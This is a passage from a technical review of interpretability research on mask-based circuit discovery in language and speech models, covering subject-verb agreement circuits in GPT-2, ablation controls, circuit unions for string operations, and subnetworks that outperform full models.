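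Lepori and colleagues also list the 15 most likely next tokens for two sentences before and after ablating the circuit. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" third and also listed "are". Ablation moved "were" to near the bottom of the list and replaced "are" with "is". For "The book from the executives", it replaced "was" and "is" with "were" and "are". Most of the other tokens were still plausible continuations, so the ablation had not destroyed the model's general ability to predict text.

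In both sentences, the new verbs agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. Two sentences are too few to establish a pattern, but the full dataset would make it easy to test for one. If the ablated model makes verbs agree with the nearest noun, it should fail mainly when that noun and the subject differ in number.

### Where the number of a noun comes from

Some part of the model has to detect a noun's number before attention can carry that information to the verb. Lepori and colleagues looked for this part using sentence beginnings such as "the farmer near the parents", which end in a distractor noun. They trained the mask to group the updates at "parents" by the number of "parents", then removed the circuit and tested whether the verb still agreed with "farmer". Because they trained the mask only on the distractor's number, damage to subject agreement would suggest that the circuit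 detects the number of nouns in general.

In GPT-2 Small, removing such a circuit from the feed-forward block of layer 0 reduced agreement nearly to chance, while random ablations had no such effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the clearest result came from the feed-forward block of layer 1. Removing the circuit in layer 0 was also very damaging, but random ablations did more harm there than in layer 1.

These results suggest that early feed-forward blocks detect the number of each noun and a later attention block moves the subject's number to where the model uses it. However, the first feed-forward block does much more than detect number. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, trained masks to find weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, these weights were concentrated in the first feed-forward block, and removing them left the models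 repeating a single frequent token. A number circuit in the same block may include neurons that matter for almost any prediction. If so, removing the circuit would disrupt many other predictions along with agreement. Measuring how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text would test this.

### What size-matched random ablation controls for

The harmless random ablations in layer 6 suggest that the damage depended on which neurons were removed rather than how many. But five random sets are a small sample. If 45 percent of all such sets were harmful, five harmless ones in a row would still occur about one time in 20. The harmless results in other blocks reduce this concern.

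The control does not test whether the chosen neurons are important for reasons unrelated to number. A mask may tend to select neurons that respond strongly to many inputs, while the random sets are drawn only from neurons the mask left out. The modular arithmetic experiments included such a case, where removing the failed circuit for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance.

Better-matched controls are possible. Chang and Bergen drew random subnetworks that matched the trained one in size and in how its weights were distributed across the model's blocks. Removing them had almost no effect. Another control is to remove a circuit trained for a different variable. The verb and pronoun circuits in layer 6 barely overlap, so researchers could remove each one and test the other kind of agreement. If removing either circuit impaired both kinds of agreement equally, the circuits would be less specific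 than their labels suggest.

Lepori and colleagues assume in their ablations that the circuit's only causal role is to compute the variable. They consider this unlikely to be completely true, but cite work on image models in which small circuits were surprisingly specific. If the assumption is false, the ablations still show that the model needs those neurons for agreement, but not that it needs them because they compute number.

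### The missing circuit in GPT-2 Medium

The pronoun result also held in GPT-2 Medium, where the most important circuit was in the attention block of layer 7. Removing it lowered accuracy on both pronouns, while random ablations did not. For subject-verb agreement, removing a circuit never lowered accuracy substantially, with only small drops at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, so the model still works when one circuit is removed.

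Earlier work on the same models partly supports this. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) set single neurons to the values they would have had if the subject's number were different, then measured how the relative probability of the two verb forms changed. In larger versions of GPT-2, the most influential neurons had weaker effects and the influence was spread over more layers. The effects were close to zero in models with random weights, so the pattern comes from training.

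A computation can be spread across several blocks without being redundant. Suppose three blocks each add 1 to the score of "are", which ends up 3 points ahead of "is". Removing one block still leaves "are" 2 points ahead, so a test that counts correct answers shows no effect, even though none of the blocks duplicates another. Finlayson and colleagues could detect such partial effects because they measured probabilities.

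A result from another model shows how large an effect might go unnoticed. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect verbs in Pythia-1B. Replacing the output of one attention head with its average value reduced the difference by about two thirds, from 3.48 to 1.15, but the model still preferred the correct verb on average.

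Size alone doesn't explain the missing circuit. Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-410M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Medium and the same vector length. In every run, a small set of heads carried the subject's number, and often one head clearly contributed the most. The heads that contributed most often changed during training even after accuracy had stabilized, so where a model computes agreement may depend partly on chance.

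The method may also have failed on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium, although the pronoun circuit shows that it can work in that model. Its loss rewards a mask for grouping updates by grammatical number, whether or not the rest of the model uses that grouping. In GPT-2 Small, circuits in most attention blocks passed the nearest-neighbor test, but only removing the one in layer 6 had much effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the search may have found neurons that separate singular from plural and missed the ones that the model relies on.

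Removing circuits from several blocks at once and measuring the correct verb's lead would help separate these explanations. If the blocks are redundant, the lead should persist until the last copy is removed. If each block contributes a share, the lead should shrink with every removal. If the lead hardly changes even after all the circuits are removed, the search probably missed the relevant neurons.

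GPT-2 Medium usually gets agreement right, so it must use the subject's number in some form. Lepori and colleagues warn, with social bias in mind, that circuit probing cannot yet show that a model does not perform a computation, and the failed search supports this. If an auditor searched a model for a circuit that computes an applicant's gender, for example, and found none, the model might still be using gender.

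### Swapping a value instead of removing it

Circuit probing cannot set a variable to a new value. This matters for agreement, where only two answers are possible. A model that has lost the subject's number should do no better than guess between "is" and "are", while one given the opposite number should consistently choose the wrong form.

Other methods can make such a swap. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head in Google's Gemma 2B that writes the subject's grammatical number as a direction in the residual stream. Changing the value along this direction could switch the predicted verb between singular and plural in both English and Spanish.

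Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of one head and 18 feed-forward neurons in Pythia-1B, partly by hand. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head in layer 13 carries the number forward, and eight more neurons act where the model predicts the verb. The researchers ran the model on "The key to the cabinet" but gave these parts the values they have for "The keys to the cabinet". The lead of "is" over "are" went from +3.48 to −2.29, averaged over sentences of this kind. Changing the subject itself takes it to −3.48, so the swap had

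$$\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)} = 83\%$$

of the full effect. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figure was 82 percent. Nothing in principle seems to rule out the same kind of swap with neurons that a trained mask has selected, as long as the two sentences have matching tokens. Applied to layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, it would be a stricter test than ablation.

Yao and colleagues also found that nearly all of the head's effect passes through a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. A mask over whole neurons may only approximate such a direction, which is another possible reason for the failed search in GPT-2 Medium.

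Different methods sometimes locate agreement in different layers. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, replaced the outputs of single heads in GPT-2 Small with those from a contrasting sentence, and found the largest effect in layer 11, which contained three of the four most influential heads. However, he used different sentences, such as "Alice walks", in which the verb directly follows the subject and the model doesn't have to retrieve the subject's number across a distractor. Finlayson and colleagues had already found that neuron effects keep growing toward the top layers when subject and verb are adjacent, but peak at layer 0 and in the upper-middle layers when other words separate them. The layer 6 and layer 11 results may therefore both be correct for the sentences used in each study.

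Africa's circuit is also incomplete. For singular subjects, 12 of the 144 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached 0.53, while the full model reached 0.88. Africa suspects that the search, which adds one head at a time, misses heads that help only in combination.

Two studies extend the question to newer models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) compares the heads involved in agreement across 29 languages and five model families. The heads were more similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject. English was closest to those languages in the third person singular, where its verbs do change. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) studies ordinary pronouns, as in "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can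 continue with "them" or "her". It describes three sets of heads. One links mentions of the same person, another detects that two nouns form a group, and the third selects the pronoun. If reflexive pronouns depend on a similar series of steps, a circuit in one block would perform only one of them.

### Masks on larger models

Researchers have since trained masks on much larger language models, though with objectives other than grouping updates by a variable. Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification on models of up to a billion weights. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the non-embedding weights closely reproduced bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. Its surprisal for each token had a correlation of 0.96 with the surprisal calculated from the true bigram statistics. Subnetworks in randomly initialized models did worse but could still reach high correlations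 when those models were given trained embeddings, so the ablation results are again the better evidence.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, trained masks over the heads and feed-forward neurons of four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They looked for components that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as the capital of France in an open question but not in a multiple-choice one. Their loss has four goals:

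- Removing the components should destroy the answer.
- Inserting their values into a prompt that no longer names France should restore it.
- Other facts and other formats should be unaffected.
- The components should be few.

When the target was the official languages of countries, removal lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on it by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Inserting the values recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost with the altered prompt.

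This design tests the specificity that Lepori and colleagues had to assume, and it includes an insertion test. But the mask is trained to cause damage when ablated, so that damage is less independent evidence than it is in circuit probing. Elhelo and colleagues evaluated the masks on new wordings of the questions, which guards against masks that fit particular prompts, but a flexible search might still find a separable set of components for many arbitrary targets. They also note that a model may store the same fact in several places, and propose repeating the search after excluding the components already found. The same procedure could test for redundancy in GPT-2 Medium.

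Some work on "subnetworks" in large models involves no mask training at all. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, calculated masks for models including Llama-3-8B directly from activation statistics. They ran the model on a small set of texts typical of a persona and gave each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \text{average of } |h_j|,$$

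where $h_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. For each output of a matrix, they kept the weights with the highest scores. A weight of 0.1 with an average input of 2 scores 0.2 and beats a weight of 0.5 with an average input of 0.2, which scores 0.1. A variant for opposite personas uses the difference between their activations.

On a test of power-seeking answers, the masked versions of Llama-3-8B matched the persona in 57 to 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 45.5 percent for prompting and 69.5 percent for fine-tuning. Gradient descent does not adjust these masks to produce the right answers, so they have less opportunity than trained masks to build a new ability. But a high score only means that a weight is large and its input is active, not that the weight causes the persona's behaviour. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and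 colleagues (2026) also avoided mask training, but they tested causation directly by switching off selected groups of heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Removing as few as five heads lowered performance on a targeted ability by up to 60 percent and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact.

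## Circuits for string operations and their combinations

Circuit probing searches one block at a time for one variable. Related methods search a whole model for the parts responsible for a behavior. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted subnetwork probing for this purpose by changing what the mask switches on and off, its training target, and what replaces a removed part. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used a similar mask to isolate circuits for ten string operations in one network, and tested whether the circuits for two operations can combine into a circuit for a third.

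### From weights to components

The original method for BERT masked weights and trained a classification head on labelled examples. Conmy and colleagues instead masked the outputs of components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and they dropped the classification head. Both changes make the procedure less able to learn a task by itself. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, so a mask over them has 156 entries. By the counting argument used for part-of-speech tags, the mask could fit every possible set of yes-or-no answers for at most 156 prompts. GPT-2 also predicts the next token through its own output layer, so it needs no separate head trained on the labels.

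The third change concerns the target. Conmy and colleagues train the mask to reproduce the full model's predictions, and measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the probability from the masked model. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every token. A mask therefore gains nothing by getting answers right that the model gets wrong.

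Training masks to match the full model's predictions also narrows the choice of masks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks over the connections between GPT-2's components, starting from different random seeds. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, where the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the masks had to match the full model's predictions, even the least similar pair had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34. When they only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair had an IoU of 0.06. However, a mask over random weights can also learn to imitate a trained model, so this target does not limit what a mask can build.

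Finally, Conmy and colleagues changed what happens to a removed component. Under a weight mask it contributes nothing. In their version it contributes the value it has on an altered prompt, for example one with different names. If its output is $z$ on the original prompt and $z'$ on the altered one, the rest of the model receives

$$m\,z + (1-m)\,z'.$$

A removed component still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common, but it no longer indicates which name is correct. Replacing a component's values with zeros can put the network in states that never occur in normal use, where the behavior of the remaining parts may reveal little about the full model. Using values from real prompts reduces this risk.

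The drawback is that a circuit may work only with support from the parts outside it. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) compared the signals that pass between GPT-2's components on original and altered prompts. On the name task, their average cosine similarity was 0.996, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. Yu and colleagues argue that removed connections can therefore still carry a lot of information about the task. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because the two prompts are meant to share almost everything except the clue to the answer, which may take up a tiny part of the vector. But it does mean that such a circuit explains the difference between two prompts and might fail if everything outside it were set to zero.

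### A test on scrambled networks

Conmy and colleagues checked whether their version of subnetwork probing finds circuits where none exist. They used a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, and the induction task, in which the model must continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the next token should be "ley". They made a "reset network" by shuffling the entries of the query, key and value matrices along one dimension. This destroys what the network has learned but preserves properties such as the average size of its activations. They then trained masks on the reset network so that its predictions would match the original network's.

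Masks on the trained network matched its predictions much better than masks on the reset network did. But subnetwork probing could also improve the match on the reset network, clearly when it replaced removed components with zeros and to some extent when it replaced them with values from altered inputs. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

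The masked reset network could have improved without performing induction. A scrambled head adds noise to the prediction, so zeroing its output can bring the prediction closer to the original even if the remaining heads do nothing useful. Replacing it with a value from another prompt leaves similar noise in place, which may be why the effect was weaker in that version. Counting how often the masked reset network predicts the repeated token would show whether the mask had made the network capable of induction or only removed noise.

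### Ten operations in one network

Mondorf and colleagues needed a network with several related skills, so they trained one on PCFG SET, a 2020 dataset in which each problem names one or more operations and the strings to apply them to. The table shows what each operation does, using letters in place of the dataset's symbols, and how often the trained network gets it exactly right.

| Operation | Input | Output | Accuracy (%) |
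|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100 |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 99.9 |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94.3 |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 98.9 |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A | 99.6 |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99.2 |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D | 84.8 |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 83.2 |
| remove first | A B, C D | C D | 97.5 |
| remove second | A B, C D | A B | 99.9 |

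The network is an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million parameters. Its encoder reads the problem, and its decoder writes the answer one symbol at a time. Both have six layers and use vectors of 512 entries. Each decoder layer has a third block, cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder.

The mask has one entry for each number in each block's output. With two blocks per encoder layer and three per decoder layer, that makes

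$$(6 \times 2 + 6 \times 3) \times 512 = 15{,}360$$

entries. This is much finer than a mask over heads, so it has more room to assemble something new. But each mask trained on 16,000 examples of one operation, and 15,360 entries cannot store even one arbitrary bit per example. Memorizing the answers is therefore not a serious concern, although the mask could still build a general rule from the network's parts.

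Mondorf and colleagues used continuous sparsification to train the masks so that the masked network would match the full network's output probabilities. They tried replacing a removed activation with its average over the examples of that operation (mean ablation) and with zero (zero ablation). Each replacement value is the same for every input and position.

Every problem in the reverse data contains the word "reverse", so the average activations over those problems can encode that the task is to reverse something. A circuit found with mean ablation therefore consists of the activations it keeps plus thousands of fixed averages that may help select the operation.

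### The faithfulness score and a check on known circuits

The KL divergence has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to compare across tasks. Mondorf and colleagues therefore report a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. If $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities of the full network and the circuit, and $r = (p+q)/2$ is their average, then

$$F = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, r) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, r)\big),$$

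with logarithms to base 2. The score is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no possible output in common.

A circuit can have high faithfulness and still give wrong answers. Suppose the full network gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 and one wrong symbol 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a faithfulness of 0.91. One that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 makes the wrong symbol more likely, but its faithfulness is still 0.79. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right.

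They tested whether the method finds the right neurons by running it on networks with known circuits. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and used the Tracr compiler to turn each one into the weights of a small transformer. The masks recovered all the neurons in the compiled circuits, with perfect faithfulness. The compiled echo program was correct only 42 percent of the time, and its circuit reproduced that behavior too, as it should when the target is the model's own output.

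The check rules out major errors in the search, but it is an easy test. The largest compiled network has six layers with one head each and vectors of 74 entries. A compiler also stores each variable in its own place, whereas training can spread a variable over many neurons or store several copies of it.

### What each circuit can do

Each circuit found with mean ablation closely reproduces the full network on its own operation. Faithfulness is above 0.94 for all six operations on one string and between 0.90 and 0.99 for the four on two strings.

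Mondorf and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other operations. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can also copy. The repeat circuit gets 90 percent of the copy problems exactly right, and the echo circuit gets 83 percent. The copy circuit cannot do the other operations. This fits the idea that echo and repeat use copying as a step. Most of the copy circuit's activations are also in the other circuits.

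To answer a copy problem correctly, however, the repeat circuit has to stop after writing the string once. A copy problem and a repeat problem with the same string differ only in the operation word, so the circuit must still respond to that word, even though it was trained only on repeat problems, which don't require this ability. The circuit therefore seems to contain some of the network's general mechanisms for following instructions, as well as those specific to repeating.

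The copy circuit, by contrast, keeps copying even on swap problems. Its faithfulness on these problems is 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols. The fixed averages from the copy data may contribute to this behavior, since they are the same whichever operation the problem requires.

The circuits for operations on two strings gave similar results whether the researchers replaced removed activations with averages or with zeros (zero ablation). With zeros, the circuits for operations on one string were less faithful, contained noticeably different activations and did not show the same cross-task patterns. The finding that the echo and repeat circuits can copy therefore depends on which replacement the researchers used. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behavior depends partly on what it excludes.

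### Circuit size and overlap

The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten. In the decoder, it keeps almost none of the feed-forward and self-attention activations but a much larger share of the cross-attention ones, though less than half in any layer. This makes sense for a task that mainly transfers symbols from input to output. The prepend circuit is the largest, with 39 percent of all activations, and also performs well on all four operations that take two strings. Mondorf and colleagues infer that more complex operations use more of the network.

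Part of the difference in size comes from the sparsity penalty. Its strength was $10^{-4}$ for operations on one string and $10^{-5}$ for operations on two. The repeat circuit keeps 19.9 percent of the activations at the stronger setting and 32.4 percent at the weaker one, which is not far below prepend. Comparisons within each group are safer because the penalty is the same. The circuit for removing the first string is larger than the one for removing the second, perhaps because removing the second only requires the network to copy until the comma.

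Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Two random sets that each contain 20 percent of the activations would have an expected IoU of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.11,$$

so the smaller circuits share more than chance would predict. For sets of 39 and 30 percent, the expected value is already 0.20. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlap more than most, with an IoU of 0.36 to 0.42, and yet they perform poorly on one another's problems. Shared activations are thus a weak guide to shared abilities.

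Mondorf and colleagues also trained five prepend masks with different random seeds and got the same circuit each time. This shows that the search is stable, but it is weaker evidence that the network has only one such circuit, because continuous sparsification draws no random masks and starts every mask entry at the same value.

### Combining two circuits

A union of two circuits keeps every activation that either mask keeps. Mondorf and colleagues replace each remaining activation with its average over the first circuit's data, so the order of the two circuits matters. The table gives accuracies in percent for four unions.

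| First and second circuit | Problems given | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6 | 0 | 78 |
| | copy | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| swap, reverse | shift | 7 | 0 | 33 |
| | reverse | 27 | 96 | 45 |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27 | 12 | 56 |
| | swap | 94 | 21 | 84 |
| | repeat | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| reverse, echo | reverse | 96 | 1 | 80 |
| | echo | 0 | 93 | 6 |

The first result is the most striking. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can perform echo, but their union solves 78 percent of echo problems. The union may be composing the two operations. After writing A B C D, a repeat circuit starts again at A, whereas a reverse circuit starts at D, the one extra symbol that echo needs.

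A less interesting explanation is that the union is a larger piece of a network that can already echo. If both circuits keep about 20 percent of the activations and their IoU is 0.25, their union keeps 0.40/1.25, or 32 percent. Adding activations to any circuit eventually restores the full network, which solves 99.9 percent of echo problems. The union solves 80 percent of copy problems, which supports this explanation. It stops after the last symbol when the operation word is "copy" and usually repeats that symbol when the word is "echo", so it responds to the operation word as the full network does, which a fixed combination of repeating and reversing would not do.

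A size-matched baseline would help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could add as many random activations to the repeat circuit as the reverse circuit contributes, then test the enlarged circuit on echo. If it also scored near 78 percent, the reverse circuit would have contributed nothing specific. Mondorf and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Researchers could also count how much of the echo circuit is already in the union.

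Neither explanation easily accounts for the losses. Joining the swap and repeat circuits lowers accuracy on repeat from 86 percent to zero. Separate modules should keep working when joined, and a union that was just a step towards the full network should not lose an operation that the full network performs well.

The fixed averages may explain these losses, because the second circuit in a union loses the averages it trained with and receives those of another operation. In the three unions where the table shows the second circuit's own operation, accuracy on it falls from 86 to 0, 93 to 6 and 96 to 45. Where the table shows the first circuit's own operation, accuracy falls only from 94 to 84 and from 96 to 80. A fifth union, of shift and echo, fits this explanation less well, because each operation kept roughly half of its accuracy. Reversing the order of the circuits would be a simple test,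 since the losses should move to the other operation if the averages are responsible.

Mondorf and colleagues cautiously suggest that a union may shift the first circuit's activations towards those of the second, and so into a region that matches some other operation the network has learned. They conclude that the network has some degree of modularity. The overlaps and the cross-task results give that conclusion some support, but the union results add little support without a baseline.

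Later results on unions are also mixed. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) trained one mask on the speech model HuBERT for each of 39 English vowels and consonants. Plain unions of two vowel circuits did much worse than the separate circuits. One cause was the difference in circuit size. Some circuits kept 2 or 3 percent of the weights and others 15 to 20 percent, so a union behaved like its larger member. The other cause was interference, where a weight that one circuit needs harms the other. Wei and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier finding that two GPT-2 circuits largely kept their abilities when joined.

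To fix this, they go through the model's matrices one at a time and let circuits share a matrix only if no circuit's score falls by more than 0.02. The merged circuits transcribed two-sound syllables with 64.8 percent accuracy, compared with 66.0 percent for separate circuits. This ability is new in the sense that no single circuit could transcribe a syllable, but the circuits are combined outside the network. One circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, other circuits identify each sound, and a template puts the two answers in order. Only 30.3 percent of the matrices use the same mask for all sounds. The procedure also multiplies masks by scale factors between 0.05 and 5, so the merged circuits adjust the model's weights as well as selecting among them. The experiment shows that circuits can share much of their structure with little loss of accuracy, but it does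 not show that two circuits compose inside the model.

### Requiring the remainder to fail

Masks that train only for faithfulness and small size may miss parts that the model uses for a task. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that makes the problem easy to see. Two heads output $x$ and $y$, and a feed-forward block computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y).$$

If both heads output 1, the result is 1. Removing one head still gives $1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$, and removing both gives 0. A sparsity penalty therefore favors dropping one head, and subnetwork probing found only one of the two. The rest of the model, which contains the other head, can still do the task.

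DiscoGP addresses this by training the remainder to fail. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, train two masks together, one over single weights and one over the connections between components. A connection mask can, for example, stop a head's output from reaching one later block while letting it reach another. Both use the Gumbel-sigmoid method of Csordás and colleagues, and everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The objective adds three terms: the circuit should give the full model's answer, both masks should be sparse, and the remainder should be unable to choose among the possible answers. For a problem $x$ with $K$ possible answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the last term, called the completeness loss, is

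$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{1-m}(y_k \mid x),$$

where $p_{1-m}$ is the probability from the model with both masks inverted. With two possible names, a remainder that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.20. At 0.5 each, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69. The goal is for the remainder to guess, not to choose the wrong answer every time. In the two-head example, this term would push both heads into the circuit.

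On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuit contains 1.79 percent of the model's weights and 2.03 percent of its connections. The circuit is 100 percent accurate, while the rest of the model is 49.2 percent accurate, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This failure is weaker evidence because the mask is trained to produce it, as with the fact-removing masks of Elhelo and colleagues. It may also be easy to achieve, since removing almost anything important can leave a model unable to choose between two words. On a test of gender agreement, Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with two methods that have no completeness loss, and the remainders from those methods also scored close to guessing, at 42.7 and 53.9 percent. The completeness loss does not require the remainder to keep its other abilities, so a mask can satisfy it by removing weights that every task needs. Adding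 a term for performance on unrelated text would make the failure more informative.

If a model fails after a circuit is removed, that also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one for its task. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit and found two circuits for the name task in GPT-2. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1 percent. Each circuit always gives the right answer. The model fails when either is removed, scoring 46.2 percent without the first and 45.8 percent without the second, even though removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's connections (93 percent) in place.

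The small overlap may be what matters here. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and found 11 connections that all the circuits shared. These 11 alone were over 90 percent accurate, so removing any of the circuits removes connections that can nearly do the task by themselves. Chen and colleagues still reject the idea of an essential core. When they split the name task into its two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each pattern that avoided the three most important of these connections, but they found no such circuits when they treated both patterns as one task. How unique a circuit looks therefore depends partly on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

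### Masks on speech models

In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These models produce vectors and have no output layer for classifying vowels or words, so they had to bring back a trained classification head. The table gives test accuracies in percent for three of their six tasks. "Full model" means the unmasked model with a trained head. In the random control, both the model and its head have fixed random weights, and only the masks are trained.

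| Task | Model | Full model | Masked model | Masked random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (15 classes) | HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Consonants (24 classes) | HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Detecting fake speech | HuBERT | 95 | 96 | 89 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 92 | 88.7 | 89 |

Wei and colleagues argue that the circuits reflect what the models learned in pretraining, because masks on random models usually do worse. The gaps of more than 20 points on consonants are evidence that pretraining contributes. But masks can also score well without it. Masks over a random network with a random head reach 77.3 percent on 15 vowels, where guessing would score about 7 percent. A masked random version of Wav2Vec 2.0 identifies vowels better than the full pretrained model does with a trained head.

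The large gains over the full models are further evidence of this. A circuit meant to explain how Wav2Vec 2.0 represents vowels should perform about as well as the model, but this one scores 30 points higher. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest that mask training may allow some adaptation, much like fine-tuning.

They also replaced the trained head on the pretrained models with a fixed random one, and accuracy hardly changed. On vowels, HuBERT's masks reached 88 percent with the random head and 89.2 percent with the trained one. They conclude that the head is not responsible for the result, which seems right. They also conclude that the relevant computation was already present in the model, but the experiment gives more reason to doubt this. A random head assigns each vowel an arbitrary direction, and pretraining cannot have fitted HuBERT's vectors to those directions. The masks must have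 changed the vectors to fit the head, so at least part of the computation behind the answer came from mask training.

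## Subnetworks that generalize better than the whole model

Like the work on speech models, other studies report subnetworks that outperform the full model. These subnetworks do better on types of sentence that were missing from the full model's training data. The studies' explanation is that the full model contains a better solution than its answers reveal. But the mask may instead have learned the new types of sentence from its own training examples.

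### Phrases in new positions

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) tested whether small transformers can handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained the transformers from scratch because a pretrained model may already have seen the combinations meant to be new. Each transformer had three encoder and three decoder layers. Some translated English into Japanese, and others did semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning.

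In the training sentences, prepositional phrases attached only to direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." The new sentences attached them to an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or to the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). A model that has learned to attach such phrases to any noun should handle both. Sentences with the phrase attached to the subject are harder in one respect, because no training sentence has a prepositional phrase so close to the beginning.

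Kumon and Yanaka trained models on 80,000 sentences and generated 30,000 more with the phrase in a new position. They froze each model, trained a hard concrete mask with one entry per weight on some of the new sentences, and scored the resulting subnetwork on the rest. They trained a separate mask for each combination of task and position. The table gives the percentage of outputs with every symbol correct, averaged over three runs.

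| Task | New position | Full model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on familiar sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Parsing | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| Parsing | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 | 98.3 |

The score of 57.0 had a spread of 18.8 points between runs. On familiar sentences, the full models scored at least 99.8 percent.

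Kumon and Yanaka conclude that some part of the trained model implements an algorithm for the new sentences. The full model solves about half of the sentences with indirect objects, so part of this ability is visible without a mask. It solves almost none of those with subjects, so nearly all of the ability would have to be hidden there. But an output counts as a failure if a single symbol is wrong, so a model that scores zero may still get most of each sentence right. The mask may have needed to correct only one recurring error. A breakdown of the full model's errors would show how much the mask changed.

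### What the mask could learn from its own examples

The masks were trained on the same construction that the test measures. Testing on different sentences rules out memorized translations, but the masks could still have learned the pattern, because both sets of sentences share a structure and vocabulary. The score of 91.4 percent therefore measures how well the model handles the construction after 300 passes of mask training on it, not how well a fixed part of the model handles a construction that is new to the whole procedure.

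Kumon and Yanaka cite Cao and colleagues for the assumption that a mask learns little by itself, but this is least plausible for masks over single weights, like theirs. Their masks kept 49.8 to 71.3 percent of the weights in each layer, close to the range where masks worked best on image networks with random weights.

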